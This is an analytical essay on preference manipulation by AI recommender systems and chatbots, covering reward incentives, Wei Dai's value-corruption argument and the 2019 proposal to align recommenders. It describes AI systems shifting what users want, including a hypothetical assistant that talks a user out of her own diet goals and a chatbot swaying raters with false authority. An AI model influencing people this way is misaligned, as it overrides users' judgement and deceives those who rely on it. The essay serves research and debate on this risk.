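# Preference manipulation by AI and its neglect in ethics, recommender and safety research

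## What preference manipulation is and which researchers have studied it

Preference manipulation means changing what a person wants in a way that bypasses their judgement or that they would not endorse. In artificial intelligence (AI), the concern is about systems that learn from people's behaviour or approval, mainly social media feeds and chatbots. These systems are meant to work out what their users want, but they can also change what users want, and their training can reward them for doing so.

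In The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019), the reporter Kevin Roose traced how Caleb Cain's politics changed as he watched YouTube, working partly from Cain's own log of more than 12,000 videos. In late 2014 Cain, a broke and depressed college dropout with liberal views, went to YouTube for help. The site recommended a self-help video by Stefan Molyneux, a talk-show host who also campaigned against feminism. In 2016 Cain watched nearly 4,000 videos, more than double the previous year's number, and most of his media diet came from far-right channels. He started calling himself a "tradcon", a traditional conservative attached to old-fashioned gender norms. In 2018 YouTube began recommending left-wing videos in the same combative style. He dismissed them as propaganda but kept watching, and by 2019 he was publicly criticizing the movement he had joined.

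A story like this involves a feedback loop. The system picks a video, and watching it slightly changes Cain's tastes. His next click reflects those changed tastes, and the company then trains the system on that click, treating it simply as evidence of what Cain likes. The data don't show whether he brought a taste to the site or acquired it there.

Cain's case illustrates the loop but doesn't prove that it happened, because a viewing log can't show how much of the change in him the software caused. He was looking for somewhere to belong, the creators were skilled, and he might have found them without the software. YouTube officials told the Times that in internal tests, viewers of an extreme video got more moderate recommendations on average, but they declined to share the data. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied the browsing of more than 300,000 YouTube users and concluded that the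 algorithm may not be the radicalisation pipeline described in earlier accounts, as Penn's Computational Social Science Lab reports in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*.

### How training can reward a change in wants

The software that served Cain his videos is a recommender system, which picks a few items, such as posts or videos, for a user from a very large number. Companies steer these systems largely by engagement, meaning measurable use of the product, such as clicks, watch time or return visits. TikTok relies on engagement from a new user's first minutes. Other networks begin by having people choose whom to follow, but Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) explain in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* that TikTok's feed starts from implicit signals, such as how long someone watches a video.

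A reward function scores outcomes, and engineers train a learning system to score highly on it. Small changes to the function matter. In 2012 YouTube gave watch time more weight than views, because creators had been using exaggerated titles to inflate their views.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a sequence of actions. If only the next click counts, a recommender does best, roughly, by showing what the user already likes. If a month of clicks counts, it can do better by showing something now that changes what the user will click on later. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that training over long horizons creates a direct incentive to shift preferences so that they become easier to satisfy. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing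 Manipulation from AI Systems*, say that an incentive exists when a behaviour raises the reward a system receives in training. An incentive in this sense does not imply a mental state. They add that the system may never act on the incentive because it lacks the data or capacity.

YouTube adopted reinforcement learning. Minmin Chen, a researcher at Google Brain, told a conference in February 2019 that it had been the site's most successful launch in two years, and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". A YouTube spokesman disputed the ranking and said the system was meant to make recommendations more accurate by offsetting a bias toward popular content. By Chen's account, the launch came after Cain's turn to the right, which the Times calls complete by November 2016, so the system probably didn't cause it.

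In learning from human feedback, companies train a chatbot on people's ratings or comparisons of its answers, so its reward comes from approval instead of clicks. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the modest example that an authoritative tone may persuade raters to accept a false answer.

### Beliefs, behaviour and preferences

A preference is what a person wants or ranks above something else, whether they show it through their choices or state it on reflection. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish beliefs, which describe how the world is, from preferences, which belong with the states of mind that concern how it ought to be. Cain came to believe that immigration threatened Western civilisation, and he also watched far more video, a change in behaviour. His new attachment to traditional gender roles was a change in preference.

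Behaviour can easily change without a change in preference. A person who hears that a restaurant has closed will eat elsewhere with no change in taste, and a recommender that introduces someone to an unfamiliar channel may have supplied only information. But behaviour and preference also influence each other. Franklin and colleagues stress that behaviour often comes before preference and produces it, which is a problem for software that infers preferences from behaviour. They cite a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that nobody can infer both a person's preferences and their degree of rationality from observed behaviour without making normative assumptions. For example, the log of a late-night viewing binge looks the same whether the cause was a deep interest or a lapse of will.

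Recent experiments suggest that AI can change people's values as well as their beliefs. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations pushed people toward stricter or more lenient moral judgements, and that the shift was still present after 14 days. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a chat of at most ten minutes moved participants' reported priorities toward personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points compared with a non-interactive AI control. The chat never explicitly mentioned values, and the effect soon faded. Both results rely on self-reports, which can be unreliable. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review decades of research in which the wording of a question helped create the preference it was meant to measure.

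### Why the line is hard to draw

Preference change is any shift in what a person wants, from any cause, good or bad. Most of it is harmless, and sometimes it is the goal. Schools try to make children care about fairness, and public health campaigns try to make people stop wanting cigarettes. Carroll, Chan and colleagues mention software that orders maths exercises to improve learning. It is designed to have an incentive to influence students and would be useless without one.

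Economists had the same argument about advertising decades ago, as David Henderson describes in an entry for Econlib, an online economics library. John Kenneth Galbraith argued in 1958 that one cannot defend production as satisfying wants if it also creates them. Friedrich Hayek answered that hardly any wants beyond food, shelter and sex are innate, and that we learn even our love of music and literature from our surroundings. Hayek was right that an outside origin doesn't discredit a want, but his reply doesn't refute Galbraith's narrower point, which also applies to feeds. If a feed helped to produce an appetite, high engagement is poor evidence that the feed serves its users well.

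Manipulation therefore has to be distinguished from other influence by how it changes preferences, and philosophers have not agreed on which ways count. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into those that define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Nagging and guilt trips count against making secrecy a requirement, because people notice them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues still lean toward requiring it. They class influence that a person knows about as persuasion if the person assents to it and as coercion if not. Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) that people can be manipulated even when they are fully aware of how the manipulation works. The question is open for video feeds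 because most users know that an algorithm picks their videos, but few could say how it is affecting them.

A feed must put something at the top, so some influence is unavoidable, but this common defence does not justify manipulation. The encyclopedia has a good reply to a similar defence of nudges, the small design choices that steer people's decisions. Some bumping is inevitable on a packed subway train, but that does not excuse a man who uses the crowding to push a rival for a job out of the closing doors.

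A person's endorsement of a change in their preferences can be an unreliable test of whether the change was good, because the change may also alter how they judge it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothes her worries about health instead. Alice ends up content with her fast food, which would have appalled her earlier self. Always siding with the earlier self doesn't solve the problem either. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems tied to people's past preferences could keep a whole society holding values it would otherwise have outgrown.

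Real cases are mixed in this way. A Washington Post analysis, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025), describes a 35-year-old woman whose feed filled with videos about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The videos led her to a doctor and a diagnosis that she says improved her life, but afterward she couldn't get them out of her feed. Using data from nearly 900 users, the Post calculated that it took 2.2 skips to undo the effect of fully watching one mental health video, compared with 1.3 for videos about cats or politics. TikTok disputes the method. Even if the figures are accurate, they measure only what the feed showed, not what users had come to want.

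### The three research communities

AI ethics researchers start from harms that people suffer now, such as biased decisions or exploitative design, and ask whose interests a system serves. They accept audits of deployed products, testimony from the people affected, and legal or historical analysis as evidence. They have their own conferences, including FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society). Most work at universities, and others work at non-profits or on company policy teams.

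Recommender researchers build and test the ranking systems themselves. They usually notice a problem when predictions fail to match what users go on to do, or when a metric falls. They test ideas on stored logs and, where they can, in live experiments that give different users different versions of a product. Chen's evidence of success was a rise of nearly 1 per cent in views across the site, and results like this settle arguments in the field. The field's main conference is RecSys. Platforms employ many of its leading researchers and control the data that the rest would need.

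AI safety researchers worry that capable systems will pursue the wrong objective and that, in the extreme case, humans could lose control of them. They accept formal models and laboratory tests of AI models as evidence, and they consider thought experiments that researchers at RecSys would not. They publish at general machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, and on internet forums. Many work at AI companies, and others work at non-profits and in a few university groups.

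Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the separation between safety and ethics research in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one field, and that 5 per cent of papers supplied more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two. The fields overlap more than those figures suggest, since by the same keyword method 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had used vocabulary from both. The study left out preprints. It also included no dedicated recommender conference, so it cannot show how separate recommender research is from the other two fields.

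Complaints from each side would partly explain the distance between ethics and engineering researchers. Many ethics researchers think that worrying about speculative catastrophes draws money and attention away from people already suffering harm. Researchers on the engineering side object that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model.

### Stuart Russell's example

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the best-known figures in AI safety, does not fit the division. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he used recommender systems as a leading example of what goes wrong when a machine pursues a fixed objective. He wrote that the way for an algorithm to maximise clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they like. He suggested that people with extreme political views are easier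 to predict, and listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

The logic is sound for a capable enough system, but the claim that this was already happening had much less support. A 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepted that it could happen in principle but doubted that it was happening. The poster reasoned that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from it should be negligible compared with the gain from matching the tastes they already have. Russell repeated the claim in his chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2021), where his source for it is a *Wired* article he had co-written.

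The same chapter lists ensuring that AI systems have no incentive to change human preferences to make them easier to satisfy as an open problem of great importance. Russell (2022) returns to this problem in *If We Succeed*. He compares the danger to the way culture and propaganda shape people to suit those already in power, and asks whether a machine should serve a person as they are in 2022 or as they will be in 2035.

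### Overlooked, set aside, or under another name

This report tests the claim that ethics, recommender and safety researchers all neglected preference manipulation. On this account, ethics researchers treated manipulation as a present harm, recommender researchers turned it into a matter of metrics, and safety researchers prioritized takeover and deception, so no one took responsibility for studying the slow change in what people want.

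One possible explanation is that researchers overlooked the problem. If so, we would expect to find warnings that drew no reply and research agendas that omit the topic without giving a reason. The problem did not go entirely unnoticed, since Russell, a prominent safety researcher, named it repeatedly in his books and articles. But others may have read his warnings and carried on as before. In 2026, Kanwal and Tran wrote that most approaches to alignment, the work of making AI do what people want, still treat human preferences as fixed targets.

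Another possible explanation is that researchers considered the problem and had reasons to set it aside. The best evidence for this would be a dated statement from someone with influence over a research agenda, saying that other risks were more urgent or that this one was intractable. Reasons given years later are weaker evidence. Obstacles should be considered separately, because they can hold back research even if nobody decided to set the problem aside. Carroll, Chan and colleagues attribute the thin literature to disputed definitions and to platforms that seldom let outsiders study them.

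The remaining possibility is that researchers studied preference manipulation under other names, such as "feedback tampering" in safety, "deceptive design" in ethics and law, and "filter bubbles" in recommender research. Because loose labels would make this easy to confirm, a study should count only if its method could detect a change in what a person wants. A survey of what people valued before and after months of use would meet this test, whatever term the study used, but a count of extreme videos in a feed would not.

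## Wei Dai's 2018 question about AI corrupting human values

In December 2018 Wei Dai, an independent researcher best known for early work on digital money, asked what could still go wrong if engineers solved the problem that worried Russell, machines pursuing the wrong objective. In a short forum post, "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety", he argued that AI systems could accidentally corrupt human values while trying to help, and that people could also use AI to corrupt each other's values on purpose.

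Dai saw several ways for the accident to happen. An AI might give people so much power, or such unfamiliar choices, that their moral development couldn't keep up. It might offer them things that part of the mind can't resist, as video games and social media already do in a weaker form. If someone asked it for help with a moral question, it might produce a wrong but extremely persuasive argument. Dai accepted that people would invent new addictions without AI, but he worried that AI would speed up such inventions more than it sped up anyone's understanding of how to handle them.

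Dai thought that when someone deliberately uses AI to corrupt people's values, the attacker would have the advantage over the defender. An attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target has accepted the new values or started acting in the attacker's interest, and AI systems learn well when success is easy to measure. A defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful discussion, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. Cutting off all outside contact would prevent manipulation, but it would have to include contact with other people, who might be repeating what an AI had told them, and it would badly hamper a person's own moral development.

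Some people would hardly mind that drawback. Someone who cares only about the glory of their god, and sees no need to reconsider, can tell an AI to block every message that might change their mind, but someone who is unsure what matters needs those messages. Simple, fixed values would therefore be easier to defend, even if everyone had equally good AI. Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, asked why Dai had singled out this problem from the other harms that competing AIs could cause, such as arms races. Dai answered that AIs might settle many conflicts by merging, but the terms would reflect how strong each side was beforehand, and open-minded people would start out weaker in a contest over values.

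### People outside their training data

Dai based his argument on two well-known failures of machine learning. Distributional shift happens when a system operates in conditions unlike those it was trained in. Issawiki's *Human safety problem* gives the example of a cleaning robot that learned its job in a factory and behaves dangerously in an office. An adversarial example is an input designed to cause an error, such as a photograph with changes too small for people to notice that make an image classifier mislabel it.

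Dai reasoned that human values also developed in a narrow range of conditions, so there was no reason to expect them to work well outside it. He had previously thought people had something like software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare cases. This reasoning persuaded him that people judge sensibly only within a small range of situations, and badly outside it. An AI that searched widely for whatever a person would like most could easily end up outside that range.

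One reader objected that a classifier can be wrong about a photograph because there is a fact about what the photograph shows, whereas no outside fact can make a person's values wrong. Dai admitted that he had no formal answer, but appealed to the intuition that some values are more arbitrary than others. Few people, for example, would defend a value they held only because a cosmic ray had hit their brain. The analogy is weakest here because it needs some version of a person's judgement to serve as the correct answer, and choosing that version is as hard as deciding whether Alice's earlier or later self should judge her diet.

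Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, disliked the word "corruption" for a similar reason. He thought it implied a clear line that nobody could draw, and that people heard it as a plea to keep values fixed. He preferred to say that society's values will evolve and that we have preferences about how. Dai replied that this wording assumes there is no moral truth that people could get wrong, which makes the problem sound easier than it may be. Christiano doubted that the difference would matter to anyone building an AI.

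### Why safety researchers had said so little

In his first comment under his own post, Dai asked why he seemed to be the first person to publicise such an obvious parallel. He had raised it with safety researchers before and mostly got no response. He wondered whether they were too focused on narrow technical problems, afraid of bad publicity, too optimistic, or under pressure from badly designed institutions. One commenter thought the topic was under-discussed but said it had come up many times under other headings, including misuse. Shah and Christiano gave the fullest answers.

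Shah thought the analogy weaker than it seemed. He expected people's quick judgements to be horribly wrong in unfamiliar situations, but he thought people should be able to notice when a situation is misleading them, because they can also reason explicitly and know the limits of their knowledge. Dai replied that explicit reasoning is often wrong in the short and medium run, and that in the long run it might reach the right answer only for the few who are especially good at it. He cited Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases in which mere humans had overcome these defences. Shah agreed on balance. He added that human reasoning has coped well with environments very unlike the ones humans evolved in, while image classifiers fail on pictures that closely resemble their training data.

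This is the only answer in the thread that would make the problem itself smaller if it were right. The 2026 experiment in which short chatbot conversations moved people's moral judgements for two weeks gives Dai some support. But a shift on a questionnaire is much less than the loss of a person's values, and nobody has tested whether time and discussion with friends would undo the shift.

Shah also suggested that researchers could leave the problem until later if they hoped to improve safety step by step as AI grows more capable, which he took to be the usual approach among people who work on safety with machine learning. Dai said they should at least acknowledge that the problem exists and needs solving eventually, and Shah agreed.

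DeepMind's safety team gave much the same reason. As an example of silence, Dai had cited his comment on the team's 2018 research agenda, which proposed to align AI agents by learning from users what to reward. A team member eventually replied that the problem was obviously important and that DeepMind was thinking about it, but that it was outside the paper's scope. The agenda dealt with one agent and one user, which the team considered the hardest technical part. Dai didn't think the problem could be separated so neatly. If a user's values give sensible answers only in familiar situations, and an agent optimises for them until it is outside those situations, many people would think it wrong to call that agent aligned with the user.

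The exchange shows that a leading laboratory knew about the problem and chose to work on another one first. Whether it was safe to wait depends on whether later researchers can undo the damage. In a related discussion, Dai doubted that anyone would reverse corruption once it had happened.

Shah's other explanations were about how researchers work. He said that papers on this topic felt harder to publish, which matters a great deal to a PhD student, though he gave no examples. This is less of an obstacle for researchers who don't need journals or conferences. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the safety community has built its own system for training, funding and self-publishing, partly because people who expect human-level AI within a few years don't want to spend time on formal papers. The community could therefore have published work on value corruption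 if its members had wanted to.

Shah said that writing publicly also takes effort, so people who agree with a post usually say nothing and people who disagree leave a comment. He therefore read silence as a weak sign of agreement, and guessed that most researchers would privately call the problem worth thinking about. He may have been right, but this explains only why Dai got few replies. Widespread agreement would make it harder to explain why almost nobody was working on the problem.

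Christiano said that he sometimes worked on Dai's problem, and described the failures of judgement that worried Dai as a special case of what he had called "corrupt states". That work overlapped with his own approach to alignment and did not measure changes in what people want, so it hardly counts as research on preference manipulation. He supported more research on Dai's problem, but said there was little doubt that he should work on something else. Dai asked him to explain, because without a reason the remark seemed to imply that people like Christiano shouldn't work on the problem, and that group might include almost everyone qualified to help. Christiano answered that he had thought a great deal about a different problem and had built up intuitions that he couldn't easily pass on. That was a good reason for Christiano, but it can't justify a whole field's choices, because someone has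 to be the first to build up expertise on Dai's problem.

### What intent alignment leaves out

Christiano had chosen to work on intent alignment. In April 2018 he had defined an AI as aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compared such an AI to a human assistant who tries hard but makes mistakes. An assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if the assistant believed the person wanted apples. Under Christiano's definition, an aligned AI can also make moral and psychological errors, and fixing those would make it better at its job without making it more aligned.

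An AI that deliberately manipulated its operator against the operator's wishes would fail this test. But Dai's first problem concerns an AI that means well. If it talks its operator into a bad moral theory while trying to help, it has made a mistake that the definition permits. The definition also permits the mistake of failing to protect the operator from somebody else's AI. Christiano told Dai that by "wants" he meant something more idealised than a person's passing wishes. An aligned AI would therefore have a reason to avoid corrupting its operator, but the definition doesn't require it to know how.

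Shah defended the division, arguing that an AI that tries to do what people want could still blunder but would be much less likely to cause human extinction. He thought it would probably realise that it should help people understand their values and avoid drastic, irreversible actions until they did. Dai thought wanting to help was the easy part. He argued that the AI would have to ask people questions to learn what they value, and some of those questions could themselves corrupt their values. It also couldn't tell which actions were drastic or irreversible until it knew what mattered to people.

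Shah conceded that he was very pessimistic about cases where an AI's operators saw no need to work out their values first. He preferred social remedies, such as persuading everyone to be cautious. Dai pointed out that anyone so confident in human coordination could use the same argument to put off alignment research too.

Christiano had originally defended the narrow definition partly because broader ones included many problems he considered much less urgent. After Dai objected, he said that he shouldn't have written this and that it was bad to use a definition to set research priorities. But he still believed that getting AI to try to help was the most urgent part. He also argued that nearly everyone known as an alignment researcher was already working on the narrower problem. If so, his definition did not cause the neglect of the broader problems, though it gave people a respectable reason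 to keep neglecting them.

Dai thought that well-motivated AI corrupting human values was about as likely to cause an existential catastrophe as badly motivated AI. He put each risk above 20 per cent if superhuman AI arrived within 20 "subjective years", which measure thinking done rather than calendar time. By his count, about 20 people worked full time on AI's motives and nobody worked on value corruption. Even if a catastrophe from value corruption were only a tenth as likely as one from bad motives, he argued, at least two researchers should work on it.

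Christiano did think that work on value corruption would achieve roughly ten times less. He said people who cared about their values could protect them with some effort, for example by reflecting in isolation and taking control of their resources only when ready, but he thought most people didn't care how their values changed. Dai answered that this made AI designers more important, since persuading a few of them would be easier than persuading all their users.

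Neither man had data to support his estimate. Dai admitted that he wasn't sure how to argue for his, and Christiano called his own a rough calculation. But Christiano said he would be happy with about ten people working on AI's motives for every one working on value drift. By that ratio, the field needed about two more researchers, so even Christiano, the leading advocate of the narrower problem of AI's motives, thought value drift was understaffed.

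### What Dai and his critics said later

Christiano told Dai that he would probably write more about changing values, and he later did so in *Decoupling deliberation from competition*. A commenter there, apparently Dai, expected the future to lose "easily >50%" of its potential value because people would fail to deliberate properly. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said that he still mostly thought about intent alignment, though he could imagine other ways for AI to go badly.

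Shah was fairly optimistic about the risk that took priority. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he gave an extremely rough estimate of a 90 per cent chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future. A 10 per cent chance of extinction still justifies work to prevent it. But the estimate doesn't cover a future in which people survive with values they would once have rejected.

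Dai came to put more weight on institutional explanations. He had also published a list of alignment problems for philosophers. Six years later, he knew of a few appreciative comments but no concrete follow-up, and wondered whether the cause was cultural or structural. In November 2025 he offered a more general explanation in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. He argued that problems leaders and policymakers find hard to understand are likely to be hard for researchers and funders too, so they are neglected. He also argued that solving the easily understood problems leads companies to deploy advanced AI sooner, which leaves less time for the rest. The moderator who selected the piece for wider circulation called the argument simple and obvious, but had never heard it before.

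The theory fits value corruption well, but it would fit a weak or badly defined problem just as well, since researchers would neglect that too. Attention to a related risk did grow. Since October 2020, Dai's list of dangers, *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, has included persuasion tools that wreck a society's ability to work out what is true. That danger concerns what people believe more than what they want. Few others have taken up value corruption itself. In autumn 2025, the AI Alignment Forum's topic page on *Human-AI Safety* was still a stub, and Dai had written four of the first seven posts listed there.

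Dai's own view of the solution may be part of the reason for this neglect. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he writes that defending people against AI manipulation may require solving metaphilosophy, the question of what makes philosophical reasoning correct. He also doubts that all the dangers he groups with manipulation, such as extreme concentration of power, can be reduced to an acceptable level without a pause in AI development that might last decades. Elsewhere he adds that the answer would have to convince everyone, even though people often adopt moral positions to gain status. A researcher who accepts all of this could reasonably choose a problem more likely to be solved in time.

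## The 2019 proposal to align recommender systems

In May 2019, five months after Dai's post, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon published *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good, and a "cause area" is a problem they might work on. Vendrov and Nixon argued that aligning recommender systems with users' values was one of the best causes available, particularly for people with skills in computer science or product design. They started from software that billions of people already used, whereas Dai had worried about what AI might do to people's values as it grew more powerful.

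The 2019 proposal argued that engagement only weakly tracks what users care about, and that a recommender should serve what a person would want with more information and more time to think. One of its examples was a system that lets people describe long-term goals, such as getting fit, in ordinary language and then shows them a few more videos that help. Another would send users a monthly summary of how they had divided their time between topics such as politics and sport, and ask what division they would prefer.

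These designs would help someone whose feed ignores their considered wishes, but they would help less if the feed had already changed those wishes, because the person would then set goals based on the new ones. The proposal came closest to studying preference change in suggesting that data scientists look for large groups of users whose viewing changes in the same way.

### Recommenders as practice for advanced AI

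Vendrov and Nixon's main argument was that work on feeds would help solve the larger problem of aligning advanced AI, because the two share technical problems.

Aligned AI and recommender systems both need ways to learn from a limited supply of good human judgements. Alignment researchers were testing their methods in small simulated worlds, whereas recommenders have millions of users who give feedback of widely varying quality, about matters as complicated as friendship and health. Both kinds of system also have to understand goals that people express in words, explain themselves and ask questions. Recommenders are under constant attack from intelligence agencies trying to sway elections and from businesses gaming the rankings. Vendrov and Nixon thought no laboratory could test a system's robustness as severely. Other researchers had recently argued that AI safety needed social scientists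 to study how people judge and reason, and Vendrov and Nixon replied that recommender companies already held the largest records of real human decisions.

Testing ideas on deployed systems would also show researchers quickly which ones work. They can see within weeks how people respond to a new method on a feed, but they have to guess how to make a machine safe when it doesn't exist yet. Early successes would then attract money and more researchers.

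Vendrov and Nixon also described how the work could backfire. People who came to trust aligned feeds might give too much power to later systems that the same methods could not control. Companies could also use methods for reducing anger in a feed to increase it instead, and a system that serves people's long-term goals has to get deeply involved in their lives. This second risk is close to preference manipulation, but Vendrov and Nixon classed it as "dual use" and did not pursue it.

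### The estimate

Vendrov and Nixon argued that companies had not already built aligned recommenders, despite the expected benefit to users, because the research was too hard and risky for any one company to fund and much of the benefit would go to others. They compared it with AlexNet, the neural network that popularised modern image recognition. Google did not fund AlexNet but invested heavily once it had succeeded. On this view, aligned recommenders were inevitable, and outsiders could only make them arrive sooner. The median guess was that 10 to 30 people working for three to five years would speed up their arrival by three years.

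To estimate what that would be worth, Vendrov and Nixon started with the time people spend on these platforms. Facebook's users spent about a billion hours a day on the site in 2017, YouTube claimed more than a billion, and Netflix counted 140 million. They took 2.4 billion hours a day as a rough total, which equals 100 million years of human life every year. They assumed that aligned recommenders would make this time 1 per cent better, a gain of 1 million quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) a year, where one QALY is a year of life in full health. A three-year head start would therefore be worth about 3 million QALYs and would take at most 150 years of researchers' work.

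The total depends almost entirely on the 1 per cent figure, which Vendrov and Nixon called conservative but did not base on any measurement. The figure covers only how people feel while using the product. They expected bigger effects on the rest of users' lives but did not quantify them. A person who enjoyed every video but came to want things they would once have rejected would add nothing to the total.

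Vendrov and Nixon estimated that thousands of people worked on recommenders but fewer than 100 worked full time on aligning them, and that another 100 could solve much of the problem within a few years. For the spillover they borrowed figures from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists. It valued the problem of AI risk at 3 billion QALYs a year and thought that doubling the field's $10 million budget would reduce the risk by about 1 per cent. They guessed that aligned recommenders would solve 1 to 10 per cent of the whole alignment problem, so they put the reduction in risk from their own proposal at 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. They then converted all these figures to 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scoring system, in which adding scores is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities.

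| Problem | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned recommenders | 8 | 6–8 | 6–7 | 20–23 |
| Risks from AI, through spillover | 15 | 6–8 | 2–3 | 23–26 |

80,000 Hours scored climate change at 20 and risks from AI at 27 on the same system, so aligning recommender systems appeared to be among the world's most urgent problems.

The spillover looks better in the scores than in the text. A reduction of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent in a problem worth 3 billion QALYs a year comes to between 300,000 and 3 million QALYs a year, about the same as the direct benefit. Yet the spillover scores three points higher, which should mean a factor of about 30, since seven points in the scale column represent a factor of 3,000.

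Vendrov wrote that he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything" but was computing them anyway. He and Nixon gave a 30 per cent chance that their picture of the world was wrong in a way that dramatically undermined the analysis. They said the direct cost of unaligned feeds could be a hundred times larger or smaller than their figure, and they could imagine the share of the alignment problem solved being anywhere from 0.1 to 90 per cent.

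Some readers doubted that more research would solve the problem. An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender did not know how anyone would measure alignment with users' interests, and another commenter called the problem political, because the algorithms already do what their makers intend. Vendrov and Nixon's side answered that most companies would adopt a well-tested measure of value to users even if it slowed their growth somewhat. Twitter had asked researchers for ways to measure the health of its conversations, and Facebook had demoted news. These two announcements are weak evidence that most companies that earn their money from attention would accept slower growth.

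### Whether feeds were doing harm

Rohin Shah, who had debated value corruption with Dai, became the proposal's most thorough critic. In 2021 he commented under Vendrov and Nixon's post and wrote a longer note on the Alignment Forum. In the note, he said that people often worry that feeds are addictive or create filter bubbles, but that he had not found good arguments for these worries.

The post had said that feeds damage relationships, reduce cognitive capacity and radicalise people, and given four links as evidence. Two led to news articles, which Shah ignored on principle. The third led to a study of what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, and he found nothing in it about damaged relationships. The fourth led to a paper on phones and cognitive capacity, but he thought email could be to blame as easily as recommenders. He was not convinced either way about whether there was a major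 problem.

Vendrov said he had come to the same view of the evidence over the past year. On 18 October 2021 a correction appeared in the post, calling the evidence for concrete harms "quite weak and speculative". It adds that the main argument doesn't depend on those harms, which is true of the spillover argument but less so of the million-QALY figure.

Shah was right about the state of the evidence, and the evidence for preference change in particular was no better. In April 2021 zdgroff, the forum poster who doubted Russell's claim that feeds were changing what people want, had asked other users for evidence. Users offered stories about people transformed by Fox News and a Facebook paper about notifications, but no study that had measured anyone's preferences. One user thought a simpler explanation fitted the facts. People click on extreme content, so a system that maximises clicks shows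 them more of it, and they become more extreme by watching. On that explanation people's politics still change, but the change does not help the system get clicks. To test it against Russell's claim, zdgroff suggested giving one group a recommender and another group none, then putting both in the same setting to see whether the first had become more predictable, but suspected that the experiment would find no effect.

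The lack of evidence also gave little reason to be confident that feeds were harmless, because outsiders could hardly test them. *Is the YouTube algorithm radicalizing you?*, a forum post from March 2021, summarised a video by Jordan Harrod on the existing research. Better studies would have needed real users' accounts or YouTube's own data, and academics were unlikely to get either. Later experiments have supported Shah on one point. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) manipulated recommendations for nearly 9,000 people and found little effect, though a short experiment cannot detect a change that takes months.

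Shah refused to defer to people who studied recommenders. As far as he could tell, they had all taken up the subject because of bad arguments, so it was unsurprising that they still saw problems there. His suspicion is reasonable, but it applies equally to people who entered AI safety because they were worried about AI.

### Whether changing a feed would help

Shah argued that without a clear problem to fix, nobody could tell whether a change to a feed would do good or harm. The systems' enormous scale would then be no advantage, since it would magnify mistakes as well as benefits. Vendrov disagreed, arguing that in most circumstances some changes would be hugely positive, such as optimising for what users say after careful reflection, letting them give instructions in ordinary language, and opening the systems to researchers.

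Shah answered with stories in which each of these goes wrong. In one, a company trains its system on thousands of careful judgements, but they are too few, and the system infers that it should encourage people to do whatever they want, including suicide. In another, people misjudge what is good for them, remove whatever fun seems unworthy, and then stop using the product. In another, people get a search box that understands them and use it to ask for proof that their political opponents are terrible, which worsens polarisation. In the last, researchers with access to a system's internals find biases, and the bad publicity forces the company to scrap a system that people liked.

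Shah offered these stories only as illustrations, not as evidence, but they do show that Vendrov's confidence was premature. A company could test most of them on a small share of its users before going further, so they are better reasons to experiment than to leave feeds alone. When another commenter argued that the incentives of social media companies were reason enough to worry, Shah likewise replied that the obvious choice was to find out whether there was a problem, through randomised trials and observational studies. He did not have time to write up his own objections as a full post.

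Shah did approve of one kind of recommender work. In *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize*, Stray (2021) accepts that social media is probably not a main driver of nationwide polarisation, and asks whether feeds could still make political conflict more constructive. This avoids Shah's objection because it starts from a known problem and treats feeds as a possible remedy, whatever the cause.

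### Whether recommenders resemble advanced AI

Even if the work did some good, Shah thought that people who wanted to make advanced AI safe should work on that directly. Aligning recommenders takes much the same skills as some alignment research, so few people would be better suited to work on recommenders instead. Vendrov and Nixon's own estimate made this hard to answer, since they thought a complete solution for recommenders would probably solve at most a tenth of the larger problem. Their best reply was that alignment researchers had nowhere else to learn from real people on a large scale. This was a fair point in 2019, but it became weaker as companies began training chatbots on human feedback. Shah's argument also does not apply to someone who values the direct benefit to users for its own sake.

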